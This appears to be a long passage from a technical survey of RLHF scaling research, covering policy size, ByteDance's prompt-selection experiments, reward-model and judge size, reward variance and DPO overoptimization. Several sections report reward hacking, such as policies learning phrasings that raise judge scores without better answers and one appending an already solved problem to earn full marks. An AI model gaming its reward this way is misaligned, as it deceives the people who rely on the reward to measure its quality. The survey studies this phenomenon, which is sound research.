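|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 60.2 | 65.8 | 5.6 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 77.2 | 87.4 | 10.2 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 83.4 | 92.4 | 9.0 | 54% |

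The smallest policy comes from another developer, so comparing the two Qwen models is safer. The larger one gained fewer points but eliminated a larger share of its errors. On AIME, a much harder competition where both had plenty of room to improve, the larger one gained more points, 25.7 compared with 20.2.

Ai2 likewise found a larger improvement on MATH at 405 billion parameters than at 70 or 8 billion, though it had trained the largest model on MATH problems alone, which may account for some of the difference. MATH performance had not levelled off when the team ran out of compute. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that, in training for tasks that require software tools, a 7-billion-parameter model learned faster than models of 3 and 1.5 billion, and that its lead grew during training. A later addition to the survey *Reinforcement Learning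 for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a large model that overtook one of 8 billion parameters while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

These results rule out a general law that larger policies gain less from reinforcement learning. They do not directly refute Hou and colleagues, because a reward model may become less accurate as the policy improves, while an answer key stays correct.

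Raychev and colleagues came closer to the original conditions in October 2026 by using learned judges and creative writing. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge and rated the stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Larger policies reached higher ratings under judges that gave only a verdict. According to a curve fitted to all the runs with such judges, doubling the policy's size adds 176 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. These ratings include any advantage the larger policy had before training, so they do not show that it gained more from training.

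The result was less favourable when the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest peak, but it did so at about step 130 of 460 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end. A comparison at the final step would therefore understate the largest policy's best gain. If the larger GLM policies also peaked early, training them for too long could partly explain why they gained less.

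## ByteDance's attempt to train on millions more prompts

The policies that Hou and colleagues trained had nearly stopped improving on benchmarks within 200,000 prompts. ByteDance already had a million policy-training prompts and collected several million more. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2025), Wei Shen, Guanlin Liu and colleagues found that training on the enlarged set brought no improvement, but adding only a small selection of the new prompts did.

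The number of new prompts is five million in the paper's text but six million in a figure caption. According to an appendix, the whole collection has about six million prompts, so the caption's number probably includes the original million.

### Three sources of reward

The new prompts came mainly from open collections of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and creative-writing tasks. The prompts needed no preference labels because an automatic system scored the policy's responses.

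For programming and some other tasks, verifiers checked the response directly, for instance by running the code. For the other tasks, a generative reward model (a language model that acts as a judge) compared the response with a reference and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. In mathematics and other reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. Creative writing has no correct answer, so the team sampled several responses from the SFT model and used a Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on human comparisons, to choose the best one as the reference.

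The judge therefore had a reliable reference only in reasoning tasks. In open-ended tasks, it compared the policy's response with whichever of the SFT model's responses another fallible reward model had rated highest.

ByteDance trained two policies with PPO, one of about 25 billion parameters and one of about 150 billion.

### The run with every prompt

The first run used all the prompts, old and new. The policy's best overall test score was 37.7, the same as the smaller policy scored when trained on only the original million. The score peaked at around step 3,500 and then gradually fell. The policy trained with the new prompts scored 1.5 points lower on unfamiliar kinds of task, and the two policies were within a point of each other on every other skill.

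The team compared policies trained for at most 4,000 steps. A run of that length has to use 1,500 prompts per step to get through six million prompts. With smaller batches, the policy would have trained on only a sample of the new prompts, so enlarging the collection would have changed the mix of tasks more than the amount of training.

Shen and colleagues examined the rewards to find the cause. For both policies, about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which means the judge rated the policy's response above the reference. The team read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references. The policies had learned phrasings that raised their scores without improving their answers, and this reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

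A figure of 90% was suspiciously high. The team had also found that RLHF only about matched best-of-5 sampling from the SFT model. A policy of that quality should beat a reference chosen from five SFT responses about half the time, and a reference chosen from a larger sample less often. Some of the high scores may still be legitimate, because the 90% figure covers all the tasks. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem might score above 0.5 simply because it explains the answer more clearly than the reference.

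### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

ByteDance's selection method, Pre-PPO, is based on the idea that if high rewards are often false, the prompts with low rewards are the ones where the policy still has something to learn and has not yet found a way to earn false rewards. The generative reward model scores the smaller policy's response to each new prompt. The team then normalizes the scores within each domain, because a domain with generally low scores could otherwise fill most of the selection. It keeps the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, or about 500,000 if there are five million new ones, and adds them to the original million.

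The team also changed the order of training. They first trained the policy on programming alone, since unit tests are hard to game, then gradually added mathematics, and finally used the full mix of tasks. This let the policy learn as much as possible from reliable rewards before reward hacking set in on the other tasks.

The next table compares policies trained with both changes to policies trained on the original million prompts in the ordinary way.

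| Policy | Test | Original prompts | Selected prompts, code and mathematics first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | First test set | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| 150 billion | First test set | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| 25 billion | Harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| 150 billion | Harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |
| 150 billion | Human evaluation | 64.4 | 67.6 | +3.2 |

The gain in human evaluation had a p-value of 0.01, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 points if the test was an ordinary two-sided one. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Only one of the five skills that people judged, science and mathematics, improved significantly, by 3.9 points (p = 0.04). The annotators also found that the new policy's code displayed incorrectly more often.

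On the harder test set, the larger policy gained 3.9 points in science and mathematics, 2.1 in coding and 1.8 in logical reasoning. Instruction following, knowledge and understanding of context changed by 0.2 points or less. Scores for single skills are not very stable, though. On standard language-processing tasks, the same policy scored 0.8 points below the baseline on the first test set and 2.7 above it on the harder one.

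The team tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and, for each policy, chose the one that scored highest on the first test set. Picking the highest of up to 40 noisy scores inflates both policies' results on that set, so the harder set gives a more reliable comparison, although the two sets share some prompts.

Most of the improvement came from prompt selection. On the harder test set, selection alone raised the larger policy's score from 34.0 to 35.1, and the new training order added another 0.3. Several of the single-skill gains in this comparison don't match the scores printed beside them, so the overall figures are safer to rely on. With the smaller policy, selection made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the baseline levelled off while the policy with selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000. When training started with code, the smaller policy passed the baseline's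 coding plateau within 1,000 steps.

Shen and colleagues see a positive trend with policy size, but two policies whose gains differ by at most 0.2 points are too little evidence for a trend. They also measured what better prompts add to RLHF, whereas Hou and colleagues measured what RLHF adds to the SFT model, so the two results do not conflict.

### What a low reward can mean

A low reward can indicate either a hard prompt or a confused one. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues assume that bad prompts lead to responses of low and uneven quality, which is nearly the opposite of ByteDance's assumption. They filter prompts by the quality of the rejected response and by the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses, and report large gains. The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because ByteDance's score is relative to a reference and can be low for a good response if the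 reference is excellent.

Difficulty is easier to study when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1−p), which is largest when p is one half and zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that this variance approximates how much the policy can learn from a prompt. Its filter drops prompts at both extremes and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2%. Pre-PPO doesn't filter out the hardest prompts, so it also keeps prompts that the policy may never answer well.

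*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) directly tests whether harder prompts are better, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with exact rewards. A filter aimed at problems the model would solve half the time had improved training. Aiming for a 25% success rate instead gave an accuracy 0.003 below that of unfiltered training (interval −0.019 to +0.012 over 24 repetitions). Harder prompts were thus no better than unselected ones when the policy had no reward model to exploit. This suggests that ByteDance's selection helped mainly by avoiding reward hacking, although the smaller of ByteDance's policies was about forty times the size of this model.

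Very difficult examples can harm DPO, but *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, describes the findings on difficulty in preference data as contradictory, with some studies favouring easier examples and others harder ones.

ByteDance also selected its prompts only once. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists many newer methods that keep updating their estimate of each prompt's difficulty as the policy changes. Some do so with almost no extra computation, by reusing the rewards from training. To save computation, ByteDance reused the smaller policy's selection for the larger one, for which many of the prompts were presumably easier. The larger policy gained at least as much, so a low score may depend more on the prompt and the reward model than on the particular policy.

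### How long each reward kept helping

Shen and colleagues followed test scores separately for tasks with different sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Typical tasks | Test scores kept rising until |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | Programming | The end of training |
| Generative reward model with a correct answer | Mathematics, logic | About step 2,800 |
| Bradley-Terry model, or generative model with a reference from the SFT model | Creative writing, role-play | About step 2,100, then fell |

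These figures help to explain the overall peak near step 3,500. The average over all tasks can keep rising after open-ended writing starts to get worse, as long as programming improves faster. If the first run followed the same timing, its best overall checkpoint came about 1,400 steps after its best checkpoint for creative writing. The timing for mathematics is less certain, because the paper describes the first run's mathematics scores as rising and then falling in one passage, and as improving throughout in another.

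Each source of reward was used on different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Creative writing might level off early under any judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by training a 7-billion-parameter policy on the same prompts with two different judges. Each prompt had its own checklist of criteria, and the policy's reward depended on how many the judge marked as met. On medical questions, the weaker judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and the stronger judge on 92%.

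On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training under the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. The prompts, policy and training settings were the same, so the judge must have caused the earlier peak.

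When Mahmoud and colleagues had leading models compare responses without the checklists, the models preferred the untrained policy even to the one trained with the stronger judge. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A reward that stays useful for longer in training can still leave out part of what people want.

In *ScalePRM* (2025), a well-trained generative reward model led to better results on competition mathematics than checking against the correct answers, once the researchers required a strict answer format. Before that, policies learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to their answers. The reward model judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test fell almost to zero.

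### Loss of diversity

Reward hacking was one of two obstacles that Shen and colleagues identified. The other was that the policy's responses became less varied as training went on. They measured this by entropy,

$$H(\pi_\theta \mid x) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses and zero when it always gives the same one.

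Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, so it may miss an excellent response that has become very rare. As responses become more alike, their rewards vary less. According to Bai and colleagues' formula for small adjustments, the policy then gains less reward for the same KL divergence.

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model can reduce reward hacking, but it does not restore lost diversity. Shen and colleagues therefore see this loss as a limit that neither better feedback nor more prompts would remove.

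ByteDance's own measurements of response diversity are harder to interpret. With the selected prompts and the new training order, the policy's responses were more varied than the baseline's in creative writing and role-play, but less varied in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. The policy improved most in reasoning and coding. A policy that has learned the right answer tends to repeat it, so falling entropy can reflect progress as well as limit it.

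Later studies of tasks with checkable answers support both points. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common algorithms reduce entropy as a side effect. Policies trained with methods that preserve entropy performed better and could still learn from new tasks. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise describes policies with almost no entropy as resistant to further training data, so extra prompts would not help at that stage.

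A common remedy for entropy collapse is Clip-Higher, which lets each update raise the probability of unlikely words further than usual. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), it prevented the collapse, but the policy still stopped improving later. Too much randomness can also obscure the reward signal. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) says only that the collapse "may represent one of the central challenges" in scaling this kind of training.

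### Scarce good prompts or a weak reward model

The team also tried keeping more of the new prompts. Performance fell noticeably when it kept 20% or 50% instead of 10%. If the new prompts numbered five million, the training sets looked like this:

| Share of new prompts kept | New prompts | New prompts as a share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500,000 | 33% |
| 20% | 1 million | 50% |
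| 50% | 2.5 million | 71% |
| 100% | 5 million | 83% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce in the real world, and suggest generating new ones with language models, as Anthropic had done for its assistant in 2022. But a weak reward model would explain the experiment's results equally well. Keeping a larger share of the prompts means adding ones with higher scores, which are the most open to reward hacking. A better reward model might have made many of them useful.

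One follow-up test supports the explanation that the reward model was weak. When the team put the rejected mathematics and logic prompts back, overall performance improved slightly. So most of the harm must have come from the other rejected prompts, such as those for creative writing and role-play, where the judge had no correct answer to rely on.

The team also examined the judge's behavior on those tasks by collecting five responses to each prompt and measuring the largest edit distance between any two, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. When the judge had no correct answer to refer to, it gave higher scores on prompts whose responses differed greatly and hardly distinguished between similar responses. Verifiers, and the same judge when given a correct answer, could tell similar responses apart. A policy trained on creative writing could therefore learn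 large, obvious differences but few subtle improvements.

Shen and colleagues suspect that learning such coarse differences first makes subtle ones harder to learn later, and that this is partly why starting with code and mathematics helps. They did not test this by ordering the prompts by edit distance, which takes a lot of computation and measures subtlety only roughly.

Amazon had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. Mathematics and coding came early and RLHF came last, so that the policy would spend less time training on a reward it could exploit. For the RLHF stage they tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a public collection that covers a wider range of tasks than the prompts they eventually chose. The reward model could not score such complex requests reliably, so the reward rose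 slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

They settled on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's older and simpler HH-RLHF collection. The model's win rate in creative writing then rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, and its other monitored benchmark scores moved by at most 1.3 points. Chang and colleagues caution that some of their conclusions come from training experience rather than full controlled comparisons. Still, the result qualifies the advantage that Hou and colleagues found in training a reward model on varied, labeled questions. Varied prompts without labels can harm a policy if its reward model can't score the responses reliably.

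A mismatch between the prompts used to train a reward model and those used for PPO can matter more than the reward model's general quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO runs with 17 reward models, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Every reward model of decent quality produced about equally good policies, but performance dropped significantly when a reward model had been trained on different prompts than those used for PPO. ByteDance's new prompts, which came mostly from open collections, may also have been unfamiliar to its reward models.

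The weak reward model explains most of the harm better than a shortage of good prompts does, but the two explanations overlap. A prompt on which one reward model often makes mistakes may still be good for training with another, so good prompts were scarce at ByteDance partly because its reward model was weak. Training on all five million new prompts with a more reliable reward model would show how much of the scarcity remained. Shen and colleagues did not try this, and outside researchers cannot repeat their experiment because the assembled prompts, the models and both test sets are private.

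## Reward models larger and smaller than the policy

ByteDance's results suggest that a more accurate reward model could have made many of the rejected prompts useful. The most direct way to improve a reward model is to enlarge it, but because it scores every response the policy generates, a larger one uses more compute at each training step. Developers therefore need to know whether a reward model can be too small for its policy.

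Evidence on whether larger reward models help is mixed. InstructGPT's largest policy, with 175 billion parameters, was trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. In OpenAI's experiments with synthetic labels, proxy reward models kept improving as they grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. At Tsinghua and Zhipu, a 32-billion-parameter reward model beat a 9-billion-parameter one on reasoning but not in open-ended chat.

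### Four reward models for one 7-billion-parameter policy

Nvidia compared reward models of four sizes in *Nemotron-Cascade*, published in December 2025. The policy was AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, a reasoning model that Nvidia had already trained on mathematics and code. Nvidia trained the reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models and tested each on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons with known preferred responses.

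| Reward model (parameters) | Size relative to the policy | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on its hard chat comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| 14 billion | 2 | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| 32 billion | 4.6 | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| 72 billion | 10 | 95.2% | 89.7% |

The preference data had 82,000 comparisons, about 46,000 of them from the human-labelled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 collections. Increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters cut errors on RewardBench by about two fifths. More preference data did less for the largest model. Nvidia also tried a 72-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained on 15 million comparisons. It did better early in reward model training but finished at 94.1%, about a point below the ordinary Qwen model.

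The team then trained the policy against each reward model with the same GRPO recipe. They sampled eight responses per prompt, used no KL penalty, and took prompts from the reward model's training data, excluding mathematics and competitive programming. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

The main test was ArenaHard, in which a language model compares the policy's answers to difficult requests with those of a fixed opponent. Such judges tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, so the team also reported scores with style control, a statistical adjustment for these features. The 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its lead after the adjustment, while the score with the 7-billion-parameter one dropped substantially. Response length also kept growing during training with the smaller reward model but was much more stable with the larger one.

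The choice of reward model also affected performance on mathematics, although the training prompts contained no mathematics. Accuracy on AIME25, the 2025 AIME competition, was about 3% higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the 7-billion-parameter one. According to the paper's text, the differences on code were within 1%, although a figure caption describes a noticeable loss with the smaller reward models.

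### How much of the gap came from the recipe

Nvidia's recipe suited the largest reward model. Smaller ones gave noisier scores, and in early experiments training against the 7-billion-parameter one soon collapsed unless the team took extra precautions. The next table shows the best checkpoint before collapse for each of three sets of precautions, all with this reward model and the same policy.

| Precautions | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | AIME25 |
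|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, equal weight for long and short responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| The same, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Limiting the rewards allowed training to run for 400 more steps. ArenaHard rose by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and AIME25 by 2.0. This is consistent with the policy learning style during the extra steps, although the differences are small and the precautions changed along with training length.

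The precautions mattered far less with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. Nvidia tested this on a different, 8-billion-parameter policy, which reached a style-controlled score of 89.1 with the precautions and 89.4 without them. A comparison that uses the same recipe for every reward model, without the precautions, therefore probably overstates the disadvantage of a small one. The AIME25 result is also less impressive than it looks, because 3% of the competition's 30 problems is about one problem, and the three runs in the table differ by two points even with the same reward model.

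A larger reward model also can't make up for what the preference data leave out. RLHF with the 72-billion-parameter reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter reasoning policy's score from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard but lowered it from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. According to Nvidia, the IFEval score fell because the qualities people prefer can conflict with such strict constraints.

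All four reward models were at least as large as the policy, so the experiment shows that a reward model of equal size can miss some of the possible gains, but not how a smaller one would perform.

### A 70-billion-parameter reward model in 2024

In an older experiment, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*) found a narrower benefit. They trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO and compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger reward model raised mathematics scores by up to 5%, but improved the other categories, including instruction following and truthfulness, only marginally.

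The study at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also compared the reward model with other things a developer could improve:

| Change, in order of importance | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|
| Better preference data | Up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness |
| PPO instead of DPO | Up to 2.5% in mathematics, 1.2% in general domains |
| A better reward model | Up to 5% in mathematics, little elsewhere |
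| Extra unlabelled prompts for policy training | Mainly in mathematics, with prompts chosen for it |

The larger reward model had a bigger effect on mathematics than the choice of algorithm, but it ranks lower overall because it hardly helped on other tasks. Its advantage was clearer when the team tested the reward models directly than when it tested the policies trained with them. Extra prompts helped most when they resembled the test questions and the reward model was large enough to score them well, which is consistent with ByteDance's later trouble with unfamiliar prompts.

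The policy was a Llama 2-generation model, so the percentages are of historical interest. The contrast with Nvidia's chat results may partly reflect how far each policy moved from its starting point. In OpenAI's synthetic experiment, proxy reward models of different sizes gave similar gold rewards while the policy was close to its starting point, and differed only as it moved further away. Nvidia trained without a KL penalty, which makes it easier for a policy to exploit the weaknesses of a small reward model. Neither team tested this explanation.

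### Judges for creative writing

Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both the policy and the judge, and included judges smaller than the policy. A judge reads two stories written for the same prompt and names the better one rather than scoring each, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. At each training step the policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge reads every pair in both orders. The trainer discards pairs on which the two verdicts cancel out and updates the policy on the rest with the DPO loss. The method is therefore DPO with fresh comparisons throughout training.

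The next table gives the gold model's Elo ratings, averaged over the five best checkpoints of each run. A difference of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Policy | Judge | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 | About 1,326 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,645 | 1,402 |

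Increasing the size of a verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters added 163 points, or about 90 per doubling, so a judge can usefully be much larger than its policy. A curve fitted to all the verdict-only runs, with judges as small as 0.6 billion parameters, gives 136 points per doubling. The gain per doubling must therefore have been larger among the smaller judges, which suggests that judges smaller than the policy limited the policy's performance. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict also improved with size, but less regularly, and the 14-billion one did slightly worse than the 8-billion one.

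In two rows of the table, the policy and judge together have 12 billion parameters. The pairing with the larger policy and smaller judge is 132 points better when the judge gives only a verdict, but 86 points worse when the judge reasons first. No single ratio of judge size to policy size is best, even within one experiment on one task.

### A larger policy and a fixed judge

Among policies of different sizes trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak whether or not the judge reasoned first. But when the judge did reason first, that peak came near step 130 of 460.

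The 4-billion policy's decline began later but was severe. Between steps 320 and 460 its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, so that the gold model would prefer the earlier checkpoint about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, the rating from its own judge rose by 163 points. By step 460, a policy trained with an untrained judge of the same size had overtaken it, at 542. (These ratings come from a separate comparison and can't be set against those in the table.)

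Raychev and colleagues consider it possible that a larger policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not identify the cause. In OpenAI's synthetic experiment, by contrast, policies with 6 billion and 1.2 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two results could be compatible if the 8-billion-parameter policy moved further from its starting point with each step. The surviving KL measurements from the creative-writing runs can't show whether it did, because later processing smoothed some of them and the team could not fully reconstruct how.

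Low accuracy on ordinary test comparisons doesn't explain the decline either. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than verdict-only judges of the same size, but the policies they trained had lower peaks in seven of eight matched settings, by 126 points on average across all eight. Judges saved at different stages of training showed the same mismatch. A 4-billion-parameter judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the same judge did 50 steps later, when its accuracy had reached 82.3%.

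The judges may have become unreliable as the policies' stories grew less like the human-written ones. The gold model may have become unreliable on these stories too, and because it was a verdict-only judge from the same family, it may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. A different and much larger judge preferred the policies trained with verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to an even split to confirm their advantage. Policies with high gold ratings could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint opened with the same line.

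### Accurate scores that lie too close together

Accuracy can fail as a guide for another reason, even when the responses are familiar. A reward model might rank a policy's responses perfectly but score them all nearly the same, leaving the policy with very little to learn from at each step. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper from Princeton, measures the spread of scores by the reward variance,

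$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

or half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Variance depends on the distances between them, and only for responses the policy is likely to give.

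The paper proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to improvement in any reward, including true quality. The proof treats training as continuous and assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a few samples.

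A small example shows how this can make a less accurate reward model more useful. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true quality between 0 and 1. Two reward models, P and Q, score them. A strong policy gives B, C and D equally often and almost never gives A. A weak policy gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C or D.

| Response | True quality | Score from P | Score from Q | Strong policy | Weak policy |
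|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.1 | Almost never | 1/2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.0 | 1/3 | Almost never |
| D | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1/3 | Almost never |

P puts all six pairs of responses in the right order. Q gets four right, because it scores C below both A and B. Both models' scores span the whole range from 0 to 1, so neither has an advantage from a wider range.

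If the policy has one adjustable number for each response and no KL penalty, its expected true quality g rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar g}{dt} = \sum_i \pi_i^2\,(g_i-\bar g)(r_i-\bar r)$$

where π_i is the probability of response i and the bars mark averages over the policy's responses. For the strong policy with reward model P, the average quality is 0.7 and the average score 0.97. B contributes (−0.3)(−0.03), C nothing and D (0.3)(0.03), which add up to 0.018. Multiplying by the squared probability, 1/9, gives 0.002. The other cases work the same way:

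| Policy | Reward model | Variance of its scores | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | P | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| Strong | Q | 0.187 | 0.027 |
| Weak | P | 0.221 | 0.047 |
| Weak | Q | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

The strong policy improves about thirteen times as fast with Q as with P, even though Q ranks two of the responses that policy often gives in the wrong order. The weak policy improves about nine times as fast with P as with Q, because P uses nearly all its range to separate A from everything else. A reward model can therefore improve a policy quickly early in training but slowly once the policy has stopped making obvious mistakes.

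In this example, the low variance of P slows training but does not lower the final quality, because D has the highest score under both reward models and the strong policy will eventually settle on D with either. If C had the highest score under Q instead, the policy trained with Q would settle on C, which has a quality of 0.7, however widely Q's scores were spread.

The algorithm matters too, because GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which removes most of the disadvantage of closely spaced scores. The strong policy's initial rate is then 0.082 with P and 0.062 with Q, so the accurate reward model is again the better one. But rescaling also magnifies errors in the scores, as it may have done for the larger GLM policies. The Princeton team found in preliminary tests that simply multiplying the rewards didn't change its results.

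### Variance in real training runs

The team tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward that kept every ranking but brought the scores closer together. All the rewards were on a common scale.

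| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

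The RLOO reinforcement-learning algorithm compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, but does not divide the difference by the standard deviation. The policy trained on the compressed gold reward improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

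After one pass, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation depends heavily on the artificial compressed reward, so it should not be taken as evidence against accuracy. The five trained proxies fall in the same order on variance as on accuracy on the policy's responses, so those runs can't separate the effects of the two. The runs are evidence against choosing a reward model by its accuracy on other models' responses, because the proxy with the best UltraFeedback score of the five was the least accurate on the policy's responses.

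### Which property sets the limit

A larger reward model from the same family is usually more accurate, but the starting model and the training data can matter more than a doubling in size. In a second experiment, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* compared four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 74.5 on RewardBench, while models with 3 billion and 2 billion parameters scored 90.9 and 88.4. Nvidia likewise found that a 14-billion-parameter reward model built on the newer Qwen3 scored 91.7%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one built on Qwen2.5.

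A wide spread of scores does not make a reward model good either. The weakest of the four public models, with a RewardBench score of 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. As a result, it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not the largest increase in gold reward. Which of the four models was best by gold reward depended on the policy.

Spread mainly determines how fast a policy learns, so it can decide the outcome when the training budget is small. It is less likely to explain the advantage of Nvidia's 72-billion-parameter reward model, because GRPO evens out the spread for each prompt, or the creative writing results, because the judges gave verdicts instead of scores. In both cases, the limit is more plausibly accuracy on the responses the policy produces as training proceeds. A larger reward model or judge helps to the extent that it is more accurate on those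 responses, and the policy's size matters because a different policy produces different responses.

A reward model can therefore be much smaller than its policy and still be useful, as InstructGPT's was, but it may stop being useful earlier in training than a larger one would. To detect when this happens, people or a more reliable model must make fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses, because the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set will not show it.

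## Longer training and larger models in direct preference optimization

More training can make a DPO policy worse, even though DPO trains no separate reward model whose scores the policy could exploit. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported that win rates under DPO and two related methods rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, often before training had gone through all the data once.

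### Three losses and seven KL budgets

The team first used supervised fine-tuning to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries. Each model then made one pass over 92,000 comparisons from OpenAI's Reddit summarization data in batches of 128, or about 720 updates.

All three methods train the policy on the margin m inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, but they use it differently. The margin is β times the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses.

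| Method | Loss | Effect once the policy ranks a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Keeps widening the margin, but ever more weakly |
| Identity preference optimization (IPO) | (m − 1)² | Pulls the margin towards 1, from either side |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | Stops when the margin reaches 1 |

The margin m includes β, so a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the two log ratios when β is 0.1 and 100 when β is 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further, and the team used seven values of β to represent seven KL budgets. Combined with three model sizes and three losses, these values gave 63 combinations.

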